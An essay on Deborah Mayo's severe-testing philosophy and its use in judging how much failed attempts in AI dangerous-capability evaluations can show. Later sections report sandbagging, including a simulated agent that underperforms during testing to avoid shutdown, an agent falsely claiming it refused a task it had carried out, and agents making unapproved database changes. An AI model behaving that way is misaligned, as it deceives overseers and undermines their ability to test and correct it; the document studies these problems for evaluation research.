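# Deborah Mayo's Severe Testing and What AI Safety Evaluations Can Show

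## What does it take for a claim to pass a severe test?

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of science at Virginia Tech, has studied since the early 1980s when data that fit a claim also support it. She argues that they do so only if the method behind them would probably have exposed the claim as false, had it been false. Mayo calls a test that meets this condition a severe test. She developed the theory in two books, *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996) and *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). It is especially relevant to reports that someone looked for something and did not find it, such as a dangerous capability in an AI model, because the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find the thing if it was there.

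Karl Popper held that scientists learn by proposing conjectures and trying hard to refute them. Mayo (2019), in *How My Book Begins*, credits him with the term "severity" but says he never adequately defined it. Mayo (2024), in *Severity as a basic concept in philosophy of statistics*, attributes this failure to his hostility to induction and his unfamiliarity with statistical methods.

Those methods came largely from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who designed tests around error probabilities around 1930. An error probability is how often a method would lead to a given mistaken conclusion over repeated use. Neyman and Pearson wanted rules that would rarely lead to mistakes in the long run. Mayo uses the same probabilities to measure how thoroughly a test probed one claim on one occasion.

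Mayo (2025), in *Excursion 1 Tour I (2nd Stop)*, an extract from the 2018 book, uses weighing scales to explain the difference. She weighs herself on three scales before and after a stay in Britain, and all three show a gain of four to five pounds. All three also weigh three one-pound books correctly both times. Mayo thinks it would be absurd to conclude only that this procedure rarely misreports weight gains in the long run, and not that she has gained weight. If she hadn't, all three scales would have to be wrong about her despite weighing the books correctly.

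### The weak and the strong principle

Mayo's severity principle has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, data that agree with a claim are not evidence for it if the method was practically guaranteed to produce that agreement and had little or no ability to find flaws in the claim. Mayo calls this "bad evidence, no test". Her favourite illustration is a Texan who fires at the side of a barn and then paints bull's-eyes around the clusters of holes. The holes agree with the hypothesis that he is a marksman, but they would have agreed with it just as well however badly he shot.

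The strong version adds that if a claim passes a test that was highly capable of finding flaws in it, and the test finds few or none, the result is evidence for the claim. Mayo thinks everyone can accept the weak principle, and says that readers who accept only that one can still agree with much of her argument.

Mayo and Spanos, in *The Error-Statistical Philosophy*, turn the idea into two conditions. A claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and if, supposing the claim false, the test would very probably have given a result that agrees with it less well. Severity, abbreviated SEV, is the probability in the second condition:

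SEV(test, data, claim) = Pr(a result that fits the claim less well than the actual one; the claim is false)

The semicolon means "calculated on the supposition that". Severity depends on the test, the data and the claim together, so no test is severe in itself. A modest claim can pass severely in an experiment that barely tests a bolder one. The supposition that a claim is false is exact within a statistical model, but outside one it can cover more possibilities than anyone can list.

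### A worked example

Mayo (2018), in *First Look at N-P Methods as Severe Tests*, imagines a water plant whose cooling system was just repaired. Discharged water much hotter than 150 degrees Fahrenheit would threaten the ecosystem. Inspectors measure the water temperature at 100 random times. Single measurements have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, so the average of 100 has a standard error of 10/√100, or 1 degree. The null hypothesis is that the true mean temperature, μ, is at most 150. The inspectors reject it if their sample mean is at least 152, which would happen about 2% of the time if μ were exactly 150.

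Suppose the sample mean is 152 and the claim is "μ is above 151". If the claim is false, μ is 151 or less, and the case hardest to tell apart from the claim is μ = 151. A lower sample mean would fit the claim less well. The observed 152 is one standard error above 151, so if μ were 151, the sample mean would fall below 152 with probability 0.84. That probability is the severity with which the claim passes. For the claim "μ is above 153", the observed mean is one standard error *below* the boundary, and the severity drops to 0.16. If the water were at 153 degrees, 84% of samples would have a mean above 152, so a mean of 152 is a poor reason to think the water is hotter than 153.

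Now suppose the sample mean is 151. It falls short of the cutoff, so this is a null result, meaning that the effect the inspectors looked for did not appear. This does not show that the plant complies. A sample mean above 151 would fit "μ is at most 150" less well, but at μ = 150 it has a probability of only 0.16. So even if the water were slightly too hot, the test would have had little chance of giving a more worrying result than it did.

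| Boundary (degrees) | Severity of "μ is above the boundary" after a sample mean of 152 | Severity of "μ is at most the boundary" after a sample mean of 151 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.977 | 0.16 |
| 151 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 152 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 153 | 0.16 | 0.977 |

A null result therefore supports only an upper bound. After a mean reading of 151 degrees, the inspectors have good grounds for claiming "at most 153", which has a severity of 0.977, but not "at most 151", which has a severity of 0.5. A more sensitive test would support a tighter bound. With four times as many measurements, the standard error would halve, and "at most 152" would have a severity of 0.977.

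Severity is easy to confuse with power, which is the probability, fixed before anyone sees the data, that a test detects an effect of a stated size. This test's power against μ = 153 is 0.84, the probability that the sample mean reaches 152 when μ is 153. Severity depends on the data. A sample mean of 151 gives "at most 153" a severity of 0.977 because it is well below the cutoff, while a mean just under 152 would give it a severity of 0.84. The test's power against 153 is therefore the lowest severity that "at most 153" can have after a null result.

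After a rejection, the relation between power and severity reverses. High power against 153 means that a result exactly at the cutoff is *weak* evidence for a mean above 153 (the severity is again 0.16). The Bactra Review's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* includes the reviewer's admission of having confused power with severity until Mayo pointed out the difference.

The severity of 0.84 is also not the probability that μ is above 151. A reader of the water-plant post observed that the two numbers are equal if one treats all temperatures as equally probable beforehand, and Mayo replied that agreeing on the numbers does not settle the disagreement about how to interpret them. With any other starting point, the numbers differ too. Suppose that records of similar repairs put μ near 149, with a standard deviation of 1. Bayes' theorem combines those records with the observed 152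 into a distribution centred on 150.5, and the probability that μ is above 151 is then about 0.24. The severity is still 0.84, because it describes what the test could do.

Such cases give rise to the base-rate objection, that a claim can pass a severe test and still be improbable. Howson's *Error Probabilities in Error* (online 2022) defends Bayesian reasoning against Mayo's 1996 book and offers a counterexample meant to show that her rule of inference is unsound. Mayo holds that being probable and being well tested are different virtues. She notes that long before 2012 physicists thought the Higgs particle probably existed, but they regarded its existence as well tested only around that year.

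*Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* raises the more technical worry that, with a fixed threshold for "severe enough", larger samples do not guarantee that the method converges on the truth. In the water plant example, if μ is exactly 150, the severity of "above 150" will exceed 0.95 in one sample out of twenty, whether the sample contains a hundred measurements or a million. Raising the threshold towards 1 as the sample grows removes the problem.

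### Trying and trying again

A severity figure is correct only if the calculation describes what the researchers actually did. Mayo calls a choice in collecting or reporting data a biasing selection effect if it makes support for a claim easier to find even when the claim is false. Her clearest example is optional stopping, which she works through with numbers in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (Mayo, 2019).

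Suppose a researcher testing whether a mean differs from zero checks after each observation whether the sample mean is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual 5% threshold, and stops as soon as it is. If the true mean is zero, a single check has a 0.05 chance of a false alarm. With repeated checks, the chance of a false alarm rises to 0.083 by the second observation, 0.193 by the tenth, 0.320 by the fiftieth, 0.375 by the hundredth and 0.531 by the thousandth. If she could keep sampling indefinitely, a false alarm would be certain. If she stops at the fiftieth observation and reports the result as if she had planned on fifty, she invites readers to assign the claim "there is an effect" a severity of 0.95. But if there were no effect, her procedure would have reached that point without a false alarm only 68% of the time.

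Many statisticians deny that any of this affects the evidence. They hold the likelihood principle: once the data are in, everything they have to tell about rival hypotheses in a model lies in the ratio of the probabilities that those hypotheses give to the data actually observed. The stopping rule drops out of that ratio. Let x be a set of observations from an experiment of planned size, and y the same observations from an experiment with optional stopping. The decision to stop depends on the data already collected and not on μ, so the change of plan multiplies the probability of the data by the same constant k under every hypothesis:

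Pr(H₀ | y) = k·Pr(x | H₀)·Pr(H₀) / [k·Pr(x | H₀)·Pr(H₀) + k·Pr(x | H₁)·Pr(H₁)]

The k's cancel, leaving Pr(H₀ | x). In 1963, the Bayesians Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage knew that a persistent researcher will eventually reject a true null hypothesis, but they still held that the data mean the same under either plan. These views are consistent because error probabilities depend on results that could have occurred but didn't, and those results are irrelevant under the likelihood principle. Sanborn and Hills, in *Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, quote Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues, who likewise say that a Bayesian may look at the data before deciding whether to gather more.

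The statistician Richard Royall accepted an uncomfortable consequence of the principle. If someone shuffles an ordinary-looking deck and turns up the ace of diamonds, the hypothesis that all 52 cards are aces of diamonds has 52 times the likelihood of the hypothesis that the deck is normal. Whatever card turns up, the hypothesis that the whole deck consists of that card has the same advantage. Royall considered the card real evidence for the trick deck and said that a low prior belief in trick decks keeps people from being fooled.

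Mayo objects that low priors cannot explain why a hypothesis dredged out of the data deserves less credit than the same hypothesis named in advance. A dredged hypothesis may be entirely believable, and the dangerous ones usually are. Selection damages the test's ability to uncover error, which a prior probability does not measure.

Mayo does not condemn every search through data. Police who compare a crime-scene sample with a whole database and find one match have searched as extensively as any data dredger, but their search can make the test more severe because they are using a reliable procedure to find the source of a known event.

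### The quarrel over Bayes factors

The dispute matters in practice because some reformers want to replace significance tests with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. When a hypothesis allows several parameter values, its probability for the data is an average over those values. On a common scale, a ratio above 10 counts as strong evidence.

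Mayo argues in *Severe Testing* (2025) that a claim can have a high Bayes factor when hardly anyone has tried to rule out its flaws. One reason is that the claim may have been selected to fit the data. If a drug trial fails and the investigators search through the patients until they find a subgroup that did well, the Bayes factor for that subgroup may be high, and it does not account for that search. The other reason is that the two hypotheses being compared need not cover all the possibilities. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it gives an infinite Bayes factor in favour of "90% of swans are white", but it does almost nothing to rule out the possibility that 30% or 60% are white.

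Mayo's article replies to Noah van Dongen, Jan Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who offered a Bayesian version of severity in 2023. They hold that there is evidence for a claim when the Bayes factor passes a threshold and the probability of misleading evidence for the claim would be low if its competitor were true. Mayo answers that this probability should be calculated supposing that the claim is false, which is a much wider condition than supposing that its competitor is true. She adds that people who accept the likelihood principle cannot consistently apply the second requirement once the data are in.

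The Bayesian side has a better defence than Mayo allows. When two exact hypotheses are named in advance and H₀ is true, the average likelihood ratio in favour of H₁ is the sum over all possible data of Pr(x; H₀) × Pr(x; H₁)/Pr(x; H₀), which is 1. Because the ratio is never negative, the probability that it reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. Mayo grants this bound but calls the case too narrow to matter. But the bound also holds under optional stopping, and for an exact null hypothesis it holds even when the alternative spreads its probability over many values, provided that the researcher fixes a proper prior distribution over those values beforehand.

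Mayo writes that optional stopping lets a Bayesian always find strong evidence against a true null hypothesis, but her calculation compares the null with whichever value fits the data best, a hypothesis picked after seeing the data. Picking the hypothesis this way does more harm than the optional stopping. Her complaints about dredged subgroups and missing alternatives still hold after this correction. She proposes only that people report the Bayes factor and add a statement of how severe a test the claim has passed, in words if they can't give numbers.

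### Severity without numbers

Deep neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of internal parameters, label photographs about as well as people do, and many researchers have inferred that they recognise objects in a similar way. In *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2023) call the evidence for this remarkably weak and use Mayo's standard to explain why. Mayo discussed their argument in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (January 2026).

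In one experiment she describes, people and networks learn to sort objects from labelled examples. The category depends on how the parts are arranged, for instance which part is above which, but nobody tells them the rule. Both correctly classify a new object whose parts are in the familiar arrangement. The experimenters then keep the same parts but swap their positions, so that what was above is now below. People change their answer but the networks don't, apparently because they had learned to classify objects by their parts, which was enough to get the training examples right.

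The difference in severity is clear without calculating a probability. As long as parts and arrangement went together, a network that ignored arrangement would have matched human answers just as well, so the match was only weak evidence of similarity. The swap was the first test that the claim of similarity could easily have failed, and the claim failed it.

Mayo suggests replacing Bowers and colleagues' term "negative results" with "falsifying results", because a null result in a significance test usually shows something much weaker, that no effect was found or at most an upper bound on the effect. The result of the swap experiment contradicts a definite claim about how the network works, assuming the experiment has no hidden flaw. This refutation is local, in keeping with her view that severe tests reach only limited parts of a large theory.

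Bowers replied under the post that journals still prefer findings of agreement. His recent example is Centaur, a model published in *Nature* that made better predictions than cognitive models in 159 of 160 psychology experiments. Bowers and colleagues changed the materials and found that Centaur could often recall 256 digits correctly, while people manage about seven. *Nature* declined their commentary, saying that no one should expect the model to replicate human behaviour in extreme situations. Another journal objected that the criticism depended on one result that different training might change. Bowers concedes that some other model might do better, but says the published one does not. If editors regularly reject such papers, networks will appear in the literature to resemble people whether or not they do, which is a biasing selection effect across a whole field.

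### Mayo on machine learning

Mayo addressed AI directly in a talk at Emory University in March 2025. *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (Mayo, 2025) is her write-up of the talk and the discussion that followed. She limited the talk to settings where people apply significance tests to machine-learning systems, and she describes herself as an outsider to the field.

Two of her cases concern audits. In one, which she calls explanation hacking, the maker of an opaque decision system has to explain why the system labelled someone high-risk. The maker can nearly always find a statistically significant correlation to offer as the reason by searching enough combinations of personal traits, even if the system actually used race or labelled people at random. Mayo takes the point from a 2023 paper by Zhou and Joachims.

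Fairness hacking, which Meding and Hagendorff describe in a 2024 paper, works in a similar way. If an auditor runs independent tests on twenty attributes at the 5% level, and none has a real disparity, there is a 64% chance that at least one test will show one. A company that wants a clean report can do the opposite and try different measures of fairness until one shows no difference. Meding and Hagendorff propose a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons (here to 0.25%). Mayo says she does not know whether such corrections can work in this setting.

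Ben Jantzen, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, argued that competitions built on benchmarks, the shared test sets on which developers compare models, are not severe tests. Contestants can submit repeatedly and adjust their models based on their place on a public leaderboard, so a score may rise even if the model does no better on new data. Mayo replied that organisers limit submissions and compute the final ranking on data that contestants never see.

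The computer scientist Ben Recht was unworried for a different reason. His mathematical analysis implies that leaderboard climbing should produce models that do badly on hidden data, but he does not see this happen and admits he has no idea why. Mayo noticed that a paper he co-wrote often found statistically significant gaps between public and hidden scores, though perhaps small ones. She remains unconvinced that leaderboard climbing is the same fault as hunting for significance, but she holds that claims about an algorithm's performance can be assessed for severity like any others. Jantzen also objected that there is little reason to think benchmarks are representative of the systems to which people will apply the models, a problem that hidden data cannot solve.

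The statistician Christian Hennig, commenting on the write-up, thought competitions were the lesser problem. In the many papers he has reviewed, authors tune their own method with great care and hardly tune the methods they compare it with. No formula corrects for this, because the tuning begins with the author's first idea and there is no count of the attempts. Hennig concluded that severe testing needs people with no stake in which method wins. Mayo wondered why the testers would have to be neutral, since competitors have every reason to point out an unfair comparison.

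## How many failed attempts show that a model lacks a dangerous capability?

Evaluators who want to show that an AI model cannot do something dangerous usually let it try many times and report that it never succeeded. Like the 151-degree reading at the water plant, this null result can support only an upper bound. The bound here is on the success rate, p, which is the probability that one attempt under stated conditions produces the dangerous outcome.

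The bound gets tighter as the number of failed attempts grows. It is simple to calculate if the attempts are independent and each would reveal the capability with the same probability p. The calculation does not account for the possibility that the evaluators prompted the model badly or that the model failed on purpose. More attempts of the same kind cannot rule out either explanation.

### Counting failures

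Suppose the model fails in all n attempts and the claim is "p is below p₀". The severity is again calculated at the boundary of the claim, p = p₀. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − p₀, so all n fail with probability (1 − p₀)ⁿ. Even one success would fit the claim less well than none, so the severity is the probability of at least one success:

SEV = 1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ

| Failed attempts, no successes | Severity of "p is below 5%" | Severity of "p is below 1%" | Severity of "p is below 0.1%" |
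|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| 299 | above 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| 520 | above 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.41 |
| 2,995 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.95 |

If a model fails all fifty attempts at a task, that is decent evidence that it succeeds less than one time in twenty, but almost no evidence that it succeeds less than one time in a thousand. After n attempts with no successes, we can claim with a severity of 0.95 that the success rate is below roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A claim about a rate ten times lower therefore needs ten times as many attempts. With 299 attempts, the claim that the success rate is below 1% has a severity of 0.95 if every attempt fails, and 0.80 if one succeeds.

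If users made a million attempts under the same conditions, a success rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 successes. At that rate, a single user would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 693 attempts. For the expected number of successes in a million attempts to be less than one, the success rate must be below one in a million. About three million failures without a success would support that claim with a severity of 0.95.

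### What existing test sets can support

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses likelihood ratios to address the same problem. Kaur defines an evaluation's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, given a fixed testing budget. When evaluators run a fixed list of prompts, the most reassuring result is no harmful output, so the likelihood ratio of that result limits how far the evaluation can shift the odds toward acceptable risk.

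Kaur's main example has 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely cited set of adversarial requests. If the elevated rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, a clean result has a probability of 0.59 at the elevated rate and 0.77 at the acceptable one. The likelihood ratio, 0.59 divided by 0.77, is also 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would lower the probability of the elevated rate only from 50% to 44%. The severity of "p is below 0.1%" is 0.41, so the evidence is weak by both measures. The numbers differ because the likelihood ratio also depends on the acceptable rate Kaur chose.

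A clean result looks like much stronger evidence when the harm is common. With an elevated rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts shifts the odds toward the acceptable rate by a factor of almost 14. Kaur calculates that when the elevated rate is above 1.33 in 1,000, a clean result is stronger evidence than one harmful output among the 520. At 1%, it is 1.4 times as strong, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

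At a rate of 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful outputs, so finding only one is evidence for the lower rate. As Kaur notes, finding none and finding one both support the lower rate once the elevated rate passes about 2.67 in 1,000. A clean result outweighs a harmful output that points the other way only in the narrow band between those two rates. If the question is whether the model can produce the harmful output at all, one reproduced case is strong evidence that it can, but no number of failed attempts rules out a very low rate.

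Kaur then compares eight evaluation suites with these requirements. Seven have the 299 prompts needed at 1%, but the largest has only 2,100 of the 2,995 needed at 0.1%. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would have a 73% chance of producing no harmful output on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts. The audit uses only each suite's size and assumes the harm rates. It also treats different kinds of tests alike, though XSTest measures needless refusals and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit is best read as a check on whether suites of these sizes could support the claims people make with them.

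Comparing two models' rates of harmful responses is harder than bounding one model's rate. Evaluators would need about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench, they have a 23% chance. For the rarest harms, using more prompts is no longer realistic. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds of elevated risk if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur thinks developers should then rely on other kinds of evidence.

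### Stopping early and testing many capabilities

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, treats the problem as a one-sided test of whether p is below a safety threshold. It concludes that several widely cited negative findings are underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. If evaluators accept the claim that p is below p₀ only when every attempt fails, the test's power to detect a rate of p₀ equals the severity in the table, because no result could favour the claim more than zero successes. Low power therefore means low severity here, which is not true of null results in general.

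Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also suggest using the sequential probability ratio test, in which the evaluator updates a likelihood ratio after every attempt and stops when it crosses a boundary fixed in advance. They report that this takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. It differs from the optional stopping that Mayo criticises because the boundaries already allow for repeated checks.

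No stopping rule can support "p is below 1%" with severity 0.95 after fewer than 299 straight failures, because a model with a success rate of exactly 1% would fail every attempt in a shorter run more than 5% of the time. Sequential plans can need fewer attempts only when compared with plans that tolerate a success or two. A fixed plan that allows one success needs 473 attempts, while a sequential plan can stop well before that if every attempt fails.

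*Optimal stopping*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a tool AISI built to halt an evaluation when the estimate of a model's performance is precise enough or has stopped changing. It reports that the tool cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% in trials on public benchmarks. An estimate near zero can look settled because a rare success has not yet occurred, so AISI made the tool require more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

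Evaluations usually cover several capabilities, so they face the same problem as fairness audits that test many attributes. If a model has ten dangerous capabilities, each with a success rate of exactly 1%, and evaluators make 299 attempts at each, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look absent because every attempt at it failed. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi supply two corrections, Bonferroni's and Simes's, which is less strict and compares the ordered p-values with a rising series of thresholds. For ten capabilities, Bonferroni's correction raises the number of attempts required at each from 299 to 528. Evaluators do not need the correction if they claim only that *all* ten rates are below 1%, and claim it only when every attempt in all ten tests fails. That claim is wrong only if at least one capability has a rate of 1% or more, and the test for that capability had at most a 5% chance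 of producing no successes.

### When attempts are not separate

Test prompts often come in families written from one template, and a model that refuses one member of a family will probably refuse the others. Kaur corrects for this with a standard method from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between their results. For families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 153 independent ones. If an expert sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the model's last reply, Kaur counts them as one attempt.

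Readers of published evaluations can seldom make such corrections. In nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, in Anthropic's report on Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts. For four of the prompts, at least one response was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were judged more harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which matters to users.

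Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, selected one claim from each of seven developers and found no suitable document for an eighth. Three of the claims came with counts, and four had no denominator. Singh's selection favoured reports of zero or near-zero results, so the sample does not show how often developers omit the denominator.

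The upper bound on a model's success rate depends heavily on whether we count attempts or tasks. OpenAI reported that o3-mini had no successes in ten runs of one task. With severity 0.95, that supports only the claim that its success rate on that task is below 26%. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of four tasks, with 30 tries at each. If we treat these as 120 independent attempts with the same chance of success, the upper bound is 2.5%. If we treat them as a sample of four tasks, the model could still solve up to 53% of similar tasks. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none of 13 challenges, a count that also combines repeated attempts at each challenge.

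The records are no better for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions in software. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) covers 102 evaluations, but only 26 of them release the step-by-step data needed to estimate a rate per attempt.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) is one audit that does report repeated runs. It gave nine models access to simulated company software and compared the database before and after each run to detect damage. In one task, the agent should have stopped until a review board approved a change. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs (16%), so a single run would have had an 84% chance of missing the problem. At that rate, evaluators need about 18 runs before the chance of seeing no damage falls below 5%. But the 95% interval for the rate is 5% to 33%, and at the lower end they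 would need about 55 runs.

No model caused damage in every run of any task, which is why Khurdi calls one-shot audits structurally blind. The result for Opus was exploratory, and Khurdi designed the tasks to produce damage at intermediate rates, so the study cannot show how often agents behave this way in ordinary work. It does show that scoring affects p. In 12 of 16 runs in which it had made the forbidden change, Llama 3.3 70B said it had refused the board-approval task. An evaluator who read only its messages would have recorded those 12 runs as safe.

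### Tasks with several steps

Some dangerous tasks are so long that a model almost never completes them. Evaluators can divide such a task into milestones, place the agent at the start of each, and count its successes. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated what a run of failures at these milestones implies. Their example was a 2024 evaluation in which Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed ten times at each of four milestones.

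If an agent must pass all four milestones in a row to complete the task, their probabilities multiply. At 97.5% confidence, forty failures divided equally among the milestones limit the agent's chance of completing the task in one uninterrupted run to about 1 in 16,600, whereas forty failures at the whole task limit it only to 1 in 11. The lower limit holds only if the evaluators have identified every route to the goal, and if the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone it reaches by itself than one where the evaluators placed it.

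It also depends on what a failure costs the agent. For B attempts, four milestones and a small success rate p at each, the chance of completion is approximately:

- B × p⁴ if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning
- (B × p)⁴ / 24 if the agent keeps all its progress

In the first case the agent always starts again and needs four successes in a row, while in the second it keeps its progress and needs four successes in any of its attempts. With a risk limit of 1 in 100, the same forty failures are enough for 169 attempts in the first case (185 by a computer-assisted proof), but only 10 in the second. The difference grows with the number of attempts. To keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, evaluators would need about 1,200 failures in the first case and 16 million in the second.

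Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues allow agents to adapt, but only if the chance of passing a milestone never exceeds its tested rate, whatever has already happened. A hidden common cause can break this condition. Suppose every attempt succeeds if a certain fact about the agent's situation is true and fails otherwise, and the fact is true in a fraction r of cases. The chance of passing two milestones in two attempts is then r, while the usual multiplication gives r².

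### A trial with 153 novices

Other studies measure how much an AI model helps a person, and their null results also provide upper bounds. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading AI models. The participants worked independently for eight weeks, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks.

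Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. At that level of confidence, the trial rules out more than a 2.62-fold increase in the completion rate from AI access, but not a 2.5-fold increase or a fall to a quarter of the rate without AI.

A rough calculation from the interval gives the severity of other claims. "AI at most doubled the completion rate" has a severity of about 0.94, "AI raised it by at most 50%" about 0.85, and "AI did not raise it" only 0.65. Anyone who cites the trial as evidence that AI didn't help novices is relying on the last claim.

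Hong and colleagues call their trial underpowered. They had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were much lower. At those rates, they estimate that the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73% power to detect a tripling. The severity of 0.94 is much higher than these power estimates because the AI group did slightly worse.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after the fact, and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The upper end matches that of the earlier interval, but the two intervals estimate different quantities. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, so a modest benefit is quite possible. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case, and the AI models date from mid-2025,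 so we can infer little from the bound about the much stronger models available now.

### The base-rate objection

The base-rate objection applies to failed attempts too. Suppose that before any testing an evaluator thinks there is a 0.9 probability that p is 1% and a 0.1 probability that it is zero. The model then fails 299 times, which has a probability of 0.0495 if p is 1% and 1 if p is zero. By Bayes' theorem:

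Pr(p = 1% | 299 failures) = 0.9 × 0.0495 / (0.9 × 0.0495 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.31

The claim "p is below 1%" has passed with severity 0.95, but this evaluator should think there is nearly a one-in-three chance that the model has the capability. According to Spanos (2010), who disagrees with them, Howson and the philosopher Peter Achinstein hold that neglecting such base rates totally undermines the severity assessment.

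Mayo answers that Howson mistook severity for the probability of a type 2 error, which is the failure to detect a real effect. Her correction does not remove the difficulty here, because with zero successes, severity is one minus the probability of such an error, and the 0.31 still follows.

Her other reply concerns the source of the prior. *Comedy Hour at the Bayesian (Epistemology) Retreat* (2012), a post on her blog, discusses Isaac, a student who gets high test scores but comes from a town where only one student in a thousand is ready for college. Critics say that Isaac is therefore probably not ready. Mayo objects that one in a thousand is the probability of picking a ready student at random, and not necessarily the probability that Isaac is ready. Achinstein accepts this criticism only for people who define probabilities as frequencies.

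Dethier, reviewing the exchange, agrees with Mayo that Howson misunderstood classical statistics. He also finds that Achinstein's version depends on largely undefended assumptions about what people care about when they evaluate hypotheses. But he thinks Mayo's arguments for her own approach are unlikely to persuade anyone who does not already favour it.

Mayo's reply is partly right for AI models. A new model is not a random draw from a population of models, so the 0.9 would be someone's judgement, and a developer could get a reassuring answer by choosing a lower number. The severity of 0.95 does not depend on that choice. But if the previous version of the same model had the capability, a regulator would be foolish to ignore that, and severity alone provides no way to include it.

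A decision also depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Kaur's rule is to release a model only if the odds of elevated risk, after testing, are at most 1/L, where L is how many times worse an unsafe release would be than a needless delay. With the example's prior odds of 9 to 1 and an L of 100, the likelihood ratio must be no more than 1/900, which requires 677 failures instead of 299.

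Even this larger number assumes that p is either 1% or zero. If the evaluator moves half of the 0.9 prior probability to a rate of 0.1%, then after 299 failures the probability of the 1% rate falls to 0.05, but the probability of the 0.1% rate rises from 0.45 to 0.73. Severity, which doesn't require a prior, also shows that 299 failures are poor evidence that p is below 0.1%, since the severity of that claim is only 0.26.

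## Would the evaluation have found the capability if the model had it?

If the conditions of a test keep a model from showing a capability, every attempt will fail for that reason, so a thousand failures are no better evidence than one that the model lacks the capability.

Let d be the fraction of cases in which an evaluation's conditions would let a capability show, among models that have it. The severity of the claim "this model could not succeed even p₀ of the time under the right conditions" is then:

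SEV = d × [1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ]

If d is 0.6 and p₀ is 1%, 299 failures give a severity of 0.57. Ten times as many give 0.60, the most that any number of attempts can give. Evaluators can only get a higher severity by raising d. d can be low because the evaluators fail to bring out the model's best performance (weak elicitation) or because the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes sandbagging easier and can also change how the model behaves.

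### Weak elicitation

Evaluators can miss an ability by trying to bring it out in the wrong way. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did. Training a model to imitate people could therefore make it perform worse than it would with its own strategy, and repeating the test would not correct the mistake.

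Redwood Research treats a team of testers as a stand-in for the people who might misuse the model. The team's failure to elicit a dangerous capability therefore limits the risk only if the team is at least as capable as those people. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch a lone terrorist, but no team can stand in for the whole research community, which keeps inventing better methods. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can repeat the evaluation as methods improve, but one that has released the model for anyone to download can't withdraw the copies if a later evaluation finds the capability.

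### Sandbagging

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) shows how sandbagging can arise without any instruction to deceive. A simulated agent picks one of five actions in each of 50 rounds of testing. The actions' average danger scores range from 2.4 to 78.4, and the agent is designed to seek high scores. But if its total reaches a threshold, the evaluators shut it down and it forfeits everything. If it stays below the threshold, it can then act freely for a long period.

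Fifty rounds of the agent's favourite action would score about 3,920, above both thresholds of 200 and 1,000, so its best policy is to choose less dangerous actions during the test. Under the strict threshold, the agent soon settles on the least dangerous one. This result follows from the assumptions that the agent has dangerous goals and knows how the evaluation works, so the simulation cannot show how many real models sandbag.

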